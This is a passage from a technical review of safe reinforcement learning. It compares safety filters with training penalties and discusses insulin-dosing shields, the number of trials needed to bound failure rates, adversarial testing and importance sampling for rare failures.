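In the quadrotor experiment, for example, the best penalty-trained policy, flying without the filter, scored higher than the best filter-trained policy flying with it. It led only because it flew outside the permitted space, and the lead disappeared when it also had to fly with the filter.

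Yang and colleagues' navigation test comes closest to a full table, covering six of the eight cells, each with and without noise. The two missing cells are those in which a policy trained without a filter is tested with one.

### How a penalty can teach distance

A penalty for falling off a cliff does not alone teach a robot to keep away from the edge. If the robot always moves exactly as commanded, the shortest path, along the edge, is safe and earns the most reward. Massiani and colleagues found that the robot can learn to keep its distance when the penalty is combined with entropy regularization, a common training method that rewards randomness in the robot's choice of actions.

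The ingredient is *entropy regularization*, a bonus for keeping the choice of action random, which algorithms such as SAC use to encourage exploration. The entropy of a policy in state $x$ is

$$\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\,|\,x)) = -\sum_u \pi(u\,|\,x)\ln \pi(u\,|\,x).$$

The entropy bonus is largest when all actions are equally likely, where it equals the logarithm of the number of actions. A robot on a grid can move in four directions, so in the open its bonus can reach $\ln 4\approx 1.39$. Next to a cliff only three moves are safe, so a robot that never falls can earn at most $\ln 3\approx 1.10$. This slightly lowers the value of states near the edge and of the states that lead to them. Training therefore steers the policy toward places from which many safe actions remain available for a long time.

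This works only if the policy treats falling as unacceptable, since otherwise the fatal fourth move counts as one more option. The full training objective therefore contains both terms:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_k\gamma^k\big(r_k+\tau\,\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\,|\,x_k))-p\,c_k\big)\Big].$$

Here $c_k$ is a cost for failure, $p$ is the penalty, and $\tau$ is the *temperature*, which sets the weight of the bonus for randomness.

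The best policy for this objective chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{q/\tau}$, where $q$ is the action's long-term value and $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose the fatal action is worth 10 less than a safe one. At a temperature of 1, the policy chooses it about once for every 22,000 times it chooses the safe one. At a temperature of 5, it does so about once for every seven. A designer who raises the temperature to get more distance therefore also has to raise the penalty to keep the fatal action rare.

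Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty can almost replace a hard constraint in a deterministic system with finitely many states and actions. For any chosen tolerance, some finite penalty keeps the probability of every unsafe action below it. The probability never reaches zero, because the policies they study give every action some chance. However, engineers usually deploy only the most probable action in each state, and that action is always safe once the penalty exceeds some finite value.

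The required penalty depends on how long a robot takes to fail after a fatal mistake. If it fails 20 steps later and the discount factor is 0.95, the penalty's value when the mistake is made is only 36% of its full size, so it must be 2.8 times as large to have the same effect as an immediate penalty. Applying the penalty as soon as the state becomes unrecoverable would avoid this, but the designer would then need to know which states are recoverable, which is also the hardest part of building a safety layer.

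### Tests with action noise

The theorem covers the training conditions, and the evidence for stronger noise is experimental. Massiani and colleagues trained SAC policies on a pendulum and on the one-legged hopper mentioned earlier. The pendulum starts upright, and the reward increases as it approaches an angle of 40 degrees. Its motor is too weak to hold it there, and reaching 90 degrees counts as failure. The reward therefore encourages the policy to approach the limit of what it can recover from.

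The tests added random noise to every action. Commands range from −2 to 2 for the pendulum and from −1 to 1 for the hopper, and the strongest noise was as large as the strongest command. The table gives the share of episodes without a failure, averaged over 25 training runs with 100 episodes each.

| Temperature | Pendulum, noise up to 1 | Pendulum, noise up to 2 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 | Hopper, noise up to 1 |
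|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

Raising the temperature from its lowest value to 0.5 increases the noise the pendulum policy can tolerate from 0.4 to 1.4, if 95% of episodes must be free of failures. The hopper also improves, but less reliably. Without noise, it fails more often at a temperature of 1 than at 0.8, and results differ widely between training runs.

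This robustness comes with lower returns. As the temperature rises, the pendulum leans less towards its target and the hopper moves more slowly or, in some runs, stands still, so part of the improvement in robustness comes from doing less of the task.

Some of the robustness may also come from practice with random actions during training. Massiani and colleagues added no noise in training, but a policy that acts randomly creates its own, and creates more at a higher temperature. They point to a grid-world example in which an agent that learns from its own random missteps walks farther from the cliff. Their tests cover only action noise. If practice explains most of the robustness, it may not extend to a heavier robot or a steady wind, which random actions don't imitate.

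They did not test a hard layer for comparison, and its performance would depend on where the noise enters. A layer can correct noise in the proposed action as it would any other unsafe action. Noise added after the layer is more dangerous, particularly if the policy keeps pushing towards the boundary. For example, the robot from the first section is allowed to approach an obstacle at a speed in metres per second equal to its gap in metres. A steady push of 0.2 m/s towards the obstacle would cause a collision, since the layer's equation puts the robot's final position 0.2 m beyond the boundary. An extra margin of 0.2 m would prevent this, but engineers must know the strength of the push to choose that margin. A policy that has learned to stay half a metre away has room to spare even if nobody expected the push.

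### A budget with nothing left over

Training with a cost budget tends to leave a smaller safety margin than a hard safety layer does. If speed earns reward and also causes collisions, the best policy drives as fast as it can without exceeding the budget, so any shift that makes collisions more likely violates the constraint.

False observations can have the same effect. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) examined attacks that slightly alter what a policy observes without changing the environment itself. Attacks designed for ordinary reinforcement learning did not always work well against policies trained with safety constraints. Two new attacks worked better. One alters observations to raise the policy's expected cost, and the other alters them to raise its expected reward.

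An attack can raise a controller's reward and still make it less safe. For example, if an attack makes a delivery robot see every obstacle as slightly farther away than it is, the robot will drive faster, deliver more parcels and hit more things. An operator who monitors only the deliveries will think that the robot has improved.

A safety layer can be relied on to prevent these collisions only if it does not share the altered reading.

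### Insulin dosing for unfamiliar patients

Insulin lowers blood glucose by different amounts in different people, and a controller can't try dangerous doses on a new patient to learn how they respond. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested whether safety learned on one simulated patient transfers to others. They used nine patient groups, combining three age groups (children, adolescents and adults) with three conditions (type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, and type 2 without one). In each group, they trained policies on a single patient with eight algorithms, using a cost for dangerous glucose levels. The policies then treated nine other patients for seven simulated days without further training.

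Every five minutes, the policy can recommend insulin, food, both or neither. The main score is *time in range*, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Values below 70 (hypoglycemia) are more immediately dangerous than values above 180. The last column shows results with a predictive shield, averaged over the three types of diabetes.

| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients | Unseen patients, with shield |
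|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 86.9% |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 86.8% |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 85.3% |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 83.7% |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 79.1% |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 79.7% |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 41.3% |

Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points on unseen patients, or two to three hours a day. PCPO lost nothing, but only because it never learned to treat its training patient. The shield brought unseen patients back to about the training patient's level for four algorithms, but recovered much less for FOCOPS and CUP. The unshielded averages used for the shield results differ from the second column by up to 3 points, so small differences in the table mean little.

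The drop is good evidence that a constraint met on one patient may fail on another, but weaker evidence against penalties themselves. Kwon and colleagues tested no policy trained without a safety cost, and such a policy's scores might have dropped just as much. They also trained on a single patient on purpose, to imitate a shortage of data. Training on many simulated patients would be equivalent to domain randomization and might well reduce the drop.

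### A soft shield and a crude hard one

The shield takes the insulin doses to which the policy assigns the highest probability, pairs each with every meal size, and predicts the patient's subsequent glucose levels. Its model combines several learned patterns of glucose change, weighted to fit the patient's recent readings, much like the model in the previous section's adaptive shield for robots. If the predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the shield lowers the probability of that combination.

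The shield is not strictly a hard layer, because it makes dangerous actions less likely without ruling them out. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from an action's *logit*, the number that the policy converts into a probability. If the policy gives a dangerous dose a probability of 90% and a safe one 10%, subtracting 5 from the dangerous dose's logit reduces its probability to 5.7%, and subtracting 10 reduces it to 0.04%.

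Kwon and colleagues compared it with a stricter shield that uses fixed rules instead of predictions. This shield forces the patient to eat when glucose is below 70, blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, and forces an insulin dose when glucose is above 250 and little insulin is still active. The table shows their results for type 1 diabetes. The risk index combines the dangers of low and high glucose, and lower is better.

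| Algorithm | Shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | none | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lag | fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lag | predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |
| CPO | none | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| CPO | fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO | predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |

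The fixed rules prevent the most low-glucose events but cause many high ones. Large corrections push glucose too low and rescue meals push it back up, so the patient swings between lows and highs. The softer shield does better overall because it predicts the delayed effect of a dose, which mattered more here than strict enforcement. A doctor worried mainly about hypoglycemia could still prefer the fixed rules.

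The predictive shield also has weaknesses. In type 1 diabetes, high-glucose events rose slightly for four of the eight algorithms, including PPO-Lag, although Kwon and colleagues write that the shield reduced both low- and high-glucose events for every algorithm. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, it made glucose more variable for three algorithms, perhaps because of sudden rescue meals. The shield hardly helped PCPO, since it can only choose among the doses the policy proposes.

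None of the rows tests a policy without any hard safety rules. Even for the "unshielded" policies, the simulator blocks insulin when measured glucose is below 70 or the last dose was too recent, and it limits the number of doses per day. Without these simple rules, the penalty-trained policies might have done considerably worse.

The shield comes with a conditional guarantee. Let $G_t$ be the patient's glucose, $\hat G_t$ the prediction and $\delta$ the accepted chance of error. If

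$$\Pr\Big[\max_t\,(\hat G_t-G_t)\le 10\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

then an action whose predicted glucose stays at or above 80 keeps the real value at or above 70 over the horizon with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The proof is a subtraction. If the prediction is never more than 10 too high and never falls below 80, the real value can't fall below 70.

It is doubtful that the model's predictions are always too high by no more than 10 mg/dL for some patients. In one evaluation, on simulated days held out from training, the average error was 2.8 mg/dL. In another, on unseen test data, it was 30 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes and 13 mg/dL for adults. Fitting the weights to each patient reduced the error by only 1–10% compared with fixed weights. These averages include errors in both directions, so they don't show how often the prediction is too high by more than 10 mg/dL. But a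 margin of 10 mg/dL looks far too small for the children, given their average error of 30 mg/dL.

Kwon and colleagues also switch off the predictive check between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where small errors made the shield overreact. This avoids needless rescue meals, but it leaves the decision to the policy when the patient is approaching or entering hypoglycemia, so what the policy learned from its safety cost still matters there.

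### What a perfect safety layer would settle

If the safety layer were perfect, a designer would not need penalties at all. This follows from the theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. Let $\Omega$ be the largest safe set and $A_{\text{safe}}(x)$ the actions after which every possible next state lies in $\Omega$. A layer $F$ is perfect if, for every state in $\Omega$,

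$$F(x,u)\in A_{\text{safe}}(x)\ \text{ for every } u,\qquad F(x,u)=u\ \text{ for every } u\in A_{\text{safe}}(x).$$

A theorem shows that if a hard safety layer replaces all unsafe actions and no others, the best return achievable with it equals the best return of any policy that never violates the constraint.

A controller with this layer executes only safe actions, so it can't do better than the best safe policy. The layer doesn't change that policy's actions, so the policy is still available. An algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary environment therefore finds the best safe policy here, without a penalty or any information about the layer.

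Both conditions matter. The vehicle described earlier is 2 units from a wall and can brake at 1, so its highest recoverable speed is 2. A layer that limits it to 1.5 is just as safe but rules out the fastest safe approach, and training cannot recover the lost speed. If the layer permits 2.1, the vehicle can crash.

A change in the dynamics can make a perfect layer unsafe or too strict. If the brakes weaken to 0.8, the highest recoverable speed at that distance falls to 1.79, and a layer that still permits 2 is unsafe. If new brakes deliver 1.25, the limit rises to 2.24 and the same layer is too strict. No single speed limit is perfect for both vehicles, because the highest limit that is safe for both is 1.79, which is 20% below what the better vehicle could safely use.

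The theorem assumes that the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. Its definition of safety depends only on which outcomes are possible, because that is all $A_{\text{safe}}$ depends on. If strong gusts become more frequent but no stronger than the layer already allows for, the layer remains perfect and the vehicle stays safe, but the policy may no longer be the best one because it was trained in calmer weather. If the gusts become stronger than the layer allows for, the safety guarantee fails too.

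The accompanying experiments use a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium that has to reach a goal or drive around a circle without touching the walls or, in the goal task, the pillars. One safety filter uses a neural network to estimate whether a state is still safe. The other simulates a fallback manoeuvre and checks that the car can come to a stop. Over five training runs per task, the simulation-based filter had no violations. The network-based filter had some because its estimates contain errors, but it had fewer than CPO or plain SAC.

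With either filter, the final return matched or exceeded that of SAC and CPO. On the circle task, the simulating filter gave a clearly higher return than the network-based one, probably because controllers that try to go fast near a wall waste many attempts by crashing.

These results support the claim that a good filter need not reduce performance. They are weaker evidence about how filters compare with penalties, because the filtered policies ran with their filters while SAC and CPO ran without one, which is the mixed comparison described at the start of this section. The experiments also don't test any distribution shift. The walls and pillars stay in place, and the benchmark supplies no equations for the car, so the simulating filter presumably makes its predictions in the same simulator that the car drives in. Those predictions would be perfect, which isn't possible with a real car.

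### Penalties in training, a layer in use

Since real layers are imperfect, a common recommendation is to discourage danger during training and still run a hard layer afterwards. A simple calculation explains its appeal. Let $p$ be the share of episodes in which the policy gets into danger that only the layer can avert, and $m$ the share of those in which the layer fails to avert it. The failure rate is then

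$$P(\text{failure}) = p\,m .$$

Suppose training with a penalty reduces $p$ from 60% to 20%. If the layer misses 1% of these cases, the failure rate falls from 0.6% to 0.2%, a difference that a test of a few hundred episodes would probably not detect. If a shift makes the layer miss 30%, the failure rate falls from 18% to 6%. The penalty is therefore most useful when the layer is unreliable, and an experiment without distribution shift will tend to underestimate its benefit.

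A shift can raise both the policy's danger rate $p$ and the layer's miss rate $m$. If a camera fails to detect glass doors, for example, the policy drives at them and the layer doesn't stop it. Multiplying $p$ by a miss rate measured in ordinary episodes would then give far too low a result, so the experimenter has to measure $m$ in the shifted episodes where the policy gets into danger.

Yang and colleagues' navigation results fit the recommendation. Adding the safety reward when training with the filter reduced failures under noise, whether the filter was on or off during testing.

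The layout tests give a reason not to apply the recommendation mechanically, because penalizing corrections in training nearly doubled SAFTER's failures on the hardest map. Such a penalty teaches the policy to avoid triggering its safety layer in the training rooms, which can produce behavior that doesn't suit narrower rooms. A penalty on collisions or lost clearance addresses the danger more directly, but Cinun and Hu did not test whether it would have done better on that map.

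Depending on its design, a safety layer can also make a penalty-trained policy fail at its task. In the docking study, penalty-trained agents that usually docked without a layer almost always failed with one that kept overriding their actions. A designer who adds a layer to a finished policy should therefore test the policy with and without it under distribution shift.

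## How many trials, and which worst cases

A risky controller can look perfect in a small test. If it violates a constraint in 2% of episodes, it will still get through 30 trials without a violation more than half the time. Readers therefore need to know how far each score could be off by chance before they compare scores.

### What a clean record proves

If a controller violates its safety condition with probability $p$ in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no violation in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

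$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The last column of the table applies the bound to a robot that makes 100 trips a day.

| Trials without a violation | Upper bound on violation rate | Violations still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | nine or ten a day |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | two a week |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | one a year |

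*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version of the bound for $k$ failures in $n$ trials. The bound is the largest failure rate at which there is a 5% chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures. In 1,000 trials, a single failure raises the bound from 0.30% to 0.47%.

The trials have to be independent, so 100 episodes of 1,000 time steps count as 100 trials, not 100,000. The bound also covers only the conditions tested, so a thousand runs without a violation in the training room do not bound the violation rate in a narrower room.

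### Thirty trials on a real robot

On their first real map, Cinun and Hu counted 22 successes in 30 trials for SAFTER and 19 for CBF-RL, the runner-up. The Wilson interval shows which true success rates are compatible with such a result. It contains every rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate $\hat p$:

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

Solving for $p$ gives the two ends of the interval:

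$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96 .$$

| Real map | Controller | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SAFTER | 22 of 30 | 56–86% |
| 1 | CBF-RL | 19 of 30 | 46–78% |
| 2 | SAFTER | 23 of 30 | 59–88% |
| 2 | CBF-CF | 5 of 30 | 7–34% |

Two intervals can overlap a little even when the rates really differ, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference. On the first map, SAFTER leads by 10 percentage points with a standard error of 12, so the true difference could be anywhere from 13 points in CBF-RL's favor to 33 in SAFTER's. An 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point difference at these success rates would require about 335 trials per controller. On the second map, SAFTER leads the runner-up by 60 points, plus or minus 20, so 30 trials are plenty.

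### Twenty-five rates from 500 episodes

For the simulated maps, Cinun and Hu report a mean and standard deviation over 25 "evaluation-seed rates". An evaluation seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a test, such as the starting positions. Cinun and Hu do not explain how they formed the 25 rates, but 500 episodes per map, divided evenly, would give 20 episodes per rate.

One of their results supports this reading. CBF-QP timed out in 0.2% of episodes on the Low Shift map, with a standard deviation of 1.0. If the episodes were split into 25 groups of 20, a single timeout would give one group a rate of 5% and the other 24 a rate of zero, which would produce exactly that mean and standard deviation.

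Even if every group tests the same policy under the same conditions, rates based on 20 episodes vary by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/20}$. The table compares this standard deviation with the reported spread, in percentage points.

| Controller and map | Success rate | Reported spread | Spread expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFTER, Low | 98.8% | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| SAFTER, Medium | 88.6% | 7.3 | 7.1 |
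| SAFTER, High | 61.4% | 10.2 | 10.9 |
| bCBF-LSE-QP, High | 67.4% | 11.7 | 10.5 |
| CBF-RL, High | 31.0% | 10.0 | 10.3 |

Nearly all of the reported spread is therefore sampling noise from small groups. Over all 500 episodes, SAFTER's average on the High map is 61.4%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus about 4 points, so the average is not uncertain by 10 points.

The same calculation helps explain why SAFTER and bCBF-LSE-QP score differently even though their safety layers enforce the same condition. On the High map, bCBF-LSE-QP's lead of 6 points is barely distinguishable from zero. On the Medium map, SAFTER's lead of 13.6 points has an interval of roughly 9 to 18, so luck in the test episodes can't explain it, though luck in training might. Cinun and Hu trained each method with five random seeds, but they do not say whether the 500 episodes cover all five policies or only one. If they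 cover only one, the gap is a real difference between two policies but weak evidence about the two methods.

### Which variation a claim has to cover

A reported spread is hard to interpret unless the study says what varied.

| Source of variation | What changes | How to average it out |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | starting state, noise and other luck in a run | run more episodes |
| Evaluation seeds | the batch of random episodes | use more seeds or larger batches |
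| Training seeds | initial weights and exploration, and so the policy | train more policies |
| Environments | layout, dynamics or opponents | test in more environments |

Testing whether one trained policy is safe in one building requires many episodes with that policy in that building. Comparing two training methods requires many training runs of each, because each run is a single sample of what the method produces. If the comparison is meant to cover new layouts, it also requires testing on many layouts.

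Suppose a method's policies succeed 70% of the time on average, but the rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation $\sigma_T$ of 10 points. With $J$ training runs and $m$ episodes for each, the standard error of the overall mean is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{J}+\frac{p(1-p)-\sigma_T^2}{Jm}} .$$

Five training runs with 100 test episodes each give a standard error of 4.9 points. Testing each policy for 10,000 episodes reduces it only to 4.5. Twenty runs with 25 episodes each reduce it to 3.0 with the same total of 500 episodes as the first design, although training 15 more policies may take far more compute than the testing.

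The robot game of Wu and colleagues shows that a large number of episodes can be misleading. Controllers trained with their safety-filter method, Safety to Competence (S2C), won 77.5% of the games in which one robot attacks and the other defends. Controllers trained with early termination, a simpler method that ends a training episode at the first violation, won 68.1%.

Each average covers 31,200 games but only five training runs. Early termination's win rate had a standard deviation of 12.5 points between runs, whereas chance in the games alone would account for about 0.6. The 95% interval for S2C's lead, calculated from the five runs, is about −6 to +25 points, so the lead is not established. In the version where both robots have the same task, the lead is 20.5 points, with an interval of roughly 10 to 31. These intervals are approximate because the policies played many of the same opponents.

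S2C's win rate varied by only 2.8 points between runs in the attack-and-defence game. This consistency may matter as much as a higher average to a team that can train only once.

Hamilton and colleagues write that the training seed partly determines whether an agent comes to depend on its safety layer, citing the larger standard deviations in the layer-off tests. For success rates, this evidence is weaker than it appears, because the mean of a set of yes-or-no results determines its standard deviation. The agents that trained with the simulated-backup switch and no penalty docked in 34% of 2D episodes with the switch off, with a standard deviation of 0.47. A mean of 0.34 always gives $\sqrt{0.34\cdot 0.66}\approx 0.47$, whether every agent docked about a third of the time or about a third of the agents always docked and the rest never did. Listing the success rate of each of the ten agents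 would distinguish these cases.

### Three ways to tilt a comparison

More trials cannot correct an unfair comparison. When Hamilton and colleagues reran published experiments, they found three practices that favored the safe learning methods.

If 10% of the possible starting states are unrecoverable and researchers exclude them only for the safe agent, the ordinary agent cannot score above 90%, however well it learns.

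Some studies let the simulation continue after the ordinary agent had crashed and could not recover. That agent then had to learn what to do with a wrecked vehicle as well as how to do the task, while the safe agent never faced that problem. Hamilton and colleagues recommend ending the episode at a crash. In their own pendulum task, they also added 5 to the reward at every step, because an agent whose rewards are mostly negative can increase its return by failing early.

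When researchers tune only the safe method, part of its advantage can come from picking a setting that scored well by chance. If ten settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points above average. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by trying additional settings for two of the competing methods.

Reporting only the best of several trained policies also inflates results. Hamilton and colleagues criticize studies that show a single training run and cite earlier work recommending at least five.

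### A failure that random tests miss

Suppose a filtered robot drives along a ledge in gusty wind. The gusts over ten time steps are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The safety layer keeps the robot on the ledge unless the gusts add up to a push of at least 10 towards the edge. Their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.16$, so the robot falls in about 0.078% of runs.

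A test of 1,000 random runs has a 46% chance of containing no falls. One or two falls would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate and might not reveal the cause. Researchers therefore use methods that deliberately search for failures.

### Adversarial search

An adversarial search looks for the disturbances that do the most damage within fixed limits. Any failure it finds proves that failure is possible, but a search that finds none may have been too weak. The lowest score found is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case score. The search does not account for how likely the disturbances are, so this score is not a failure probability.

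In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) apply such a search to a simulated four-legged robot with a safety filter. A neural network trained as an adversary observes the robot's chosen action, then pushes the robot's torso with up to 50 newtons at any point and in any direction. An episode counts as unsafe if a corner of the torso comes within 10 cm of the ground.

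Like FAITH, the filter uses a safety critic. Its critic, $Q(x,u,d)$, estimates the smallest future safety margin after action $u$ and push $d$, assuming that the adversary also plays as well as possible. With $V(x)$ for the best margin the robot can secure from its current state, the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies

$$\min_d Q(x,u,d)\ \ge\ \beta\big(V(x)\big).$$

The function $\beta$ sets how much of the current margin must remain after the next step. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with this filter, in 38% of trials with a filter that switches to a backup controller, and in 16% without a filter. With no failures, the upper bound on this filter's failure rate against this adversary is 5.8%.

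Finding the worst push exactly would take too long at run time, so the filter uses a network to predict it. The same network then generates the pushes in the test, so the filter faces only pushes it already predicts. A different adversary might do more damage, so a stronger test would freeze each filtered controller and train a new adversary against it.

Oh and colleagues did something close to this on a simpler pendulum task, computing the most damaging disturbance separately for each of three filters. All three stayed safe in 20 runs that started near the edges of their safe sets. One of them used a barrier function that is not valid under the pendulum's motor limits, so passing even this test does not prove that a filter's certificate is correct.

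### Opponents as worst cases

In a competitive game, the disturbance is an opponent looking for weaknesses. Wu and colleagues measure how much such an opponent could gain by *exploitability*. With $V^*$ for the value that a player can guarantee with perfect play and $J(\pi,\pi')$ for policy $\pi$'s expected payoff against opponent $\pi'$,

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi)=V^*-\min_{\pi'}J(\pi,\pi').$$

If both robots have the same task, $V^*$ is zero, and exploitability is how badly the policy does against its worst opponent. Wu and colleagues prove that exploitability is zero for an equilibrium policy with a perfect safety filter, as long as the opponent also takes only safe actions.

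No experiment can try every opponent, so Wu and colleagues used a pool of policies from nine methods and took the best result any of them achieved, measured as its share of wins minus its share of losses. The strongest opponent scored 0.11 against S2C and between 0.54 and 0.75 against the other methods. The pool included opponents without safety filters, which the theorem does not cover.

These figures are estimates of a lower bound on exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock looks unexploitable if the pool contains only rock and scissors. S2C beat every other method on average, so the pool may have contained few opponents that could expose its weaknesses. Training a new opponent against S2C would be a harder test.

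Wu and colleagues also had a person play against the real robot, ten times for each method and role. As attacker, the robot reached the line in seven trials with S2C and five with early termination, but ten trials each are too few to tell which method is better. As defender, a policy trained with CPO, the cost-budget method, had no violations, but it only wandered across the field and never stopped the attacker. With only ten trials, the upper bound on its violation rate is still 26%.

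Some trials were more demanding than others, because a person adapts to the robot. The human's peak speed averaged 2.14 m/s against the S2C attacker and 0.74 m/s against the attacker trained with an adaptive penalty. A stronger robot can make its opponent play harder, so the same success rate may be a stronger result for one policy than for another.

### The most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing also searches for failures, but it prefers likely ones. It usually treats the search as a reinforcement learning problem. The learner chooses the disturbances and receives a reward for causing a failure and for keeping the disturbances probable:

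$$\max_{d_1,\dots,d_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(d_k)\quad\text{subject to the run ending in a failure.}$$

One gust of 10 would push the robot over the ledge, and so would ten gusts of 1. For normally distributed gusts, each gust lowers the log-probability by half its square. The single gust lowers it by 50 and the ten small ones by 5 in total, so the steady wind is $e^{45}$ times as likely. Adaptive stress testing would therefore find the steady wind, from which the engineer would learn that the layer needs to track accumulated drift.

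The search finds one sequence of disturbances that makes the robot fail. It does not give a failure rate, because many other sequences also cause failure and the search does not add up their probabilities.

### Importance sampling

To estimate the probability of a rare failure, the experimenter can make it common in the test and then correct for having done so. Let $\mu_n$ be the ordinary distribution of conditions and $\mu_p$ the one used in the test. Each run with conditions $\theta_i$ gets the weight $w(\theta_i)=\mu_n(\theta_i)/\mu_p(\theta_i)$. With $\ell_i=1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

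$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(\theta_i)\,\ell_i .$$

On average this gives the right answer, because the test distribution cancels out:

$$\mathbb E_{\mu_p}[w\ell]=\int\frac{\mu_n(\theta)}{\mu_p(\theta)}\,\ell(\theta)\,\mu_p(\theta)\,d\theta=\int \ell(\theta)\,\mu_n(\theta)\,d\theta=P_{\text{fail}} .$$

For the ledge, the experimenter can sample around the most likely failure by raising the mean of every gust from 0 to 1. About half of the runs then end in a fall. A run whose gusts add up to $S$ gets the weight $e^{5-S}$, so a fall at $S=10$ counts as 0.0067 of a fall. After 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.005 percentage points on a failure rate of 0.078%. Ordinary testing would need roughly 360,000 runs to be as precise.

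The method can badly underestimate the failure rate if the experimenter overlooks a way the robot can fail. Suppose there is a second ledge on the other side. The true failure rate doubles, but gusts with a mean of 1 almost never push the robot that way. The estimate stays at 0.078%, with the same small standard error.

Dietrich and colleagues guard against this by drawing some of the runs from the ordinary distribution. If a share $\alpha$ comes from the distribution aimed at failures, no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and 1,000 runs per test, only about a third of tests would include a fall from the second ledge, so this safeguard does not replace a broad search.

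Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on an automatic cruise control. Engineers had computed the safe starting states for brakes that deliver 8 m/s², but the simulated brakes delivered 3 m/s². Of the supposedly safe starts, 0.845% led to a collision, almost all of them close to the boundary. A random test of 100 starts would find no collisions 43% of the time. The researchers trained a model to find the region where collisions occur and then sampled it heavily, which gave much tighter bounds than random testing with the same number of runs.

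Importance sampling helped only slightly on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, where the model missed some of the failures. After a million runs, the upper bound on the failure rate was 1.38% with importance sampling and 1.43% without it; the true rate was about 1.37%. Neither system had a safety filter. Failures of filtered controllers may cluster similarly, since a filter with an optimistic model fails mainly near the boundary of its safe set.

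Weighted results also need a different confidence bound, because the $3/n$ rule assumes that every failure counts the same. With $\hat V$ for the variance of the weighted results and $W$ for the largest possible weight, the following holds with a confidence of at least $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is now the accepted chance of error:

$$P_{\text{fail}}\ \le\ \hat P_{\text{fail}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7\,W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)} .$$

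At 95% confidence with $W=2$, the last term alone is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 runs and 0.017 percentage points after 100,000. Importance sampling can therefore estimate a rare failure rate well with far fewer runs than it needs to guarantee that the rate is low.
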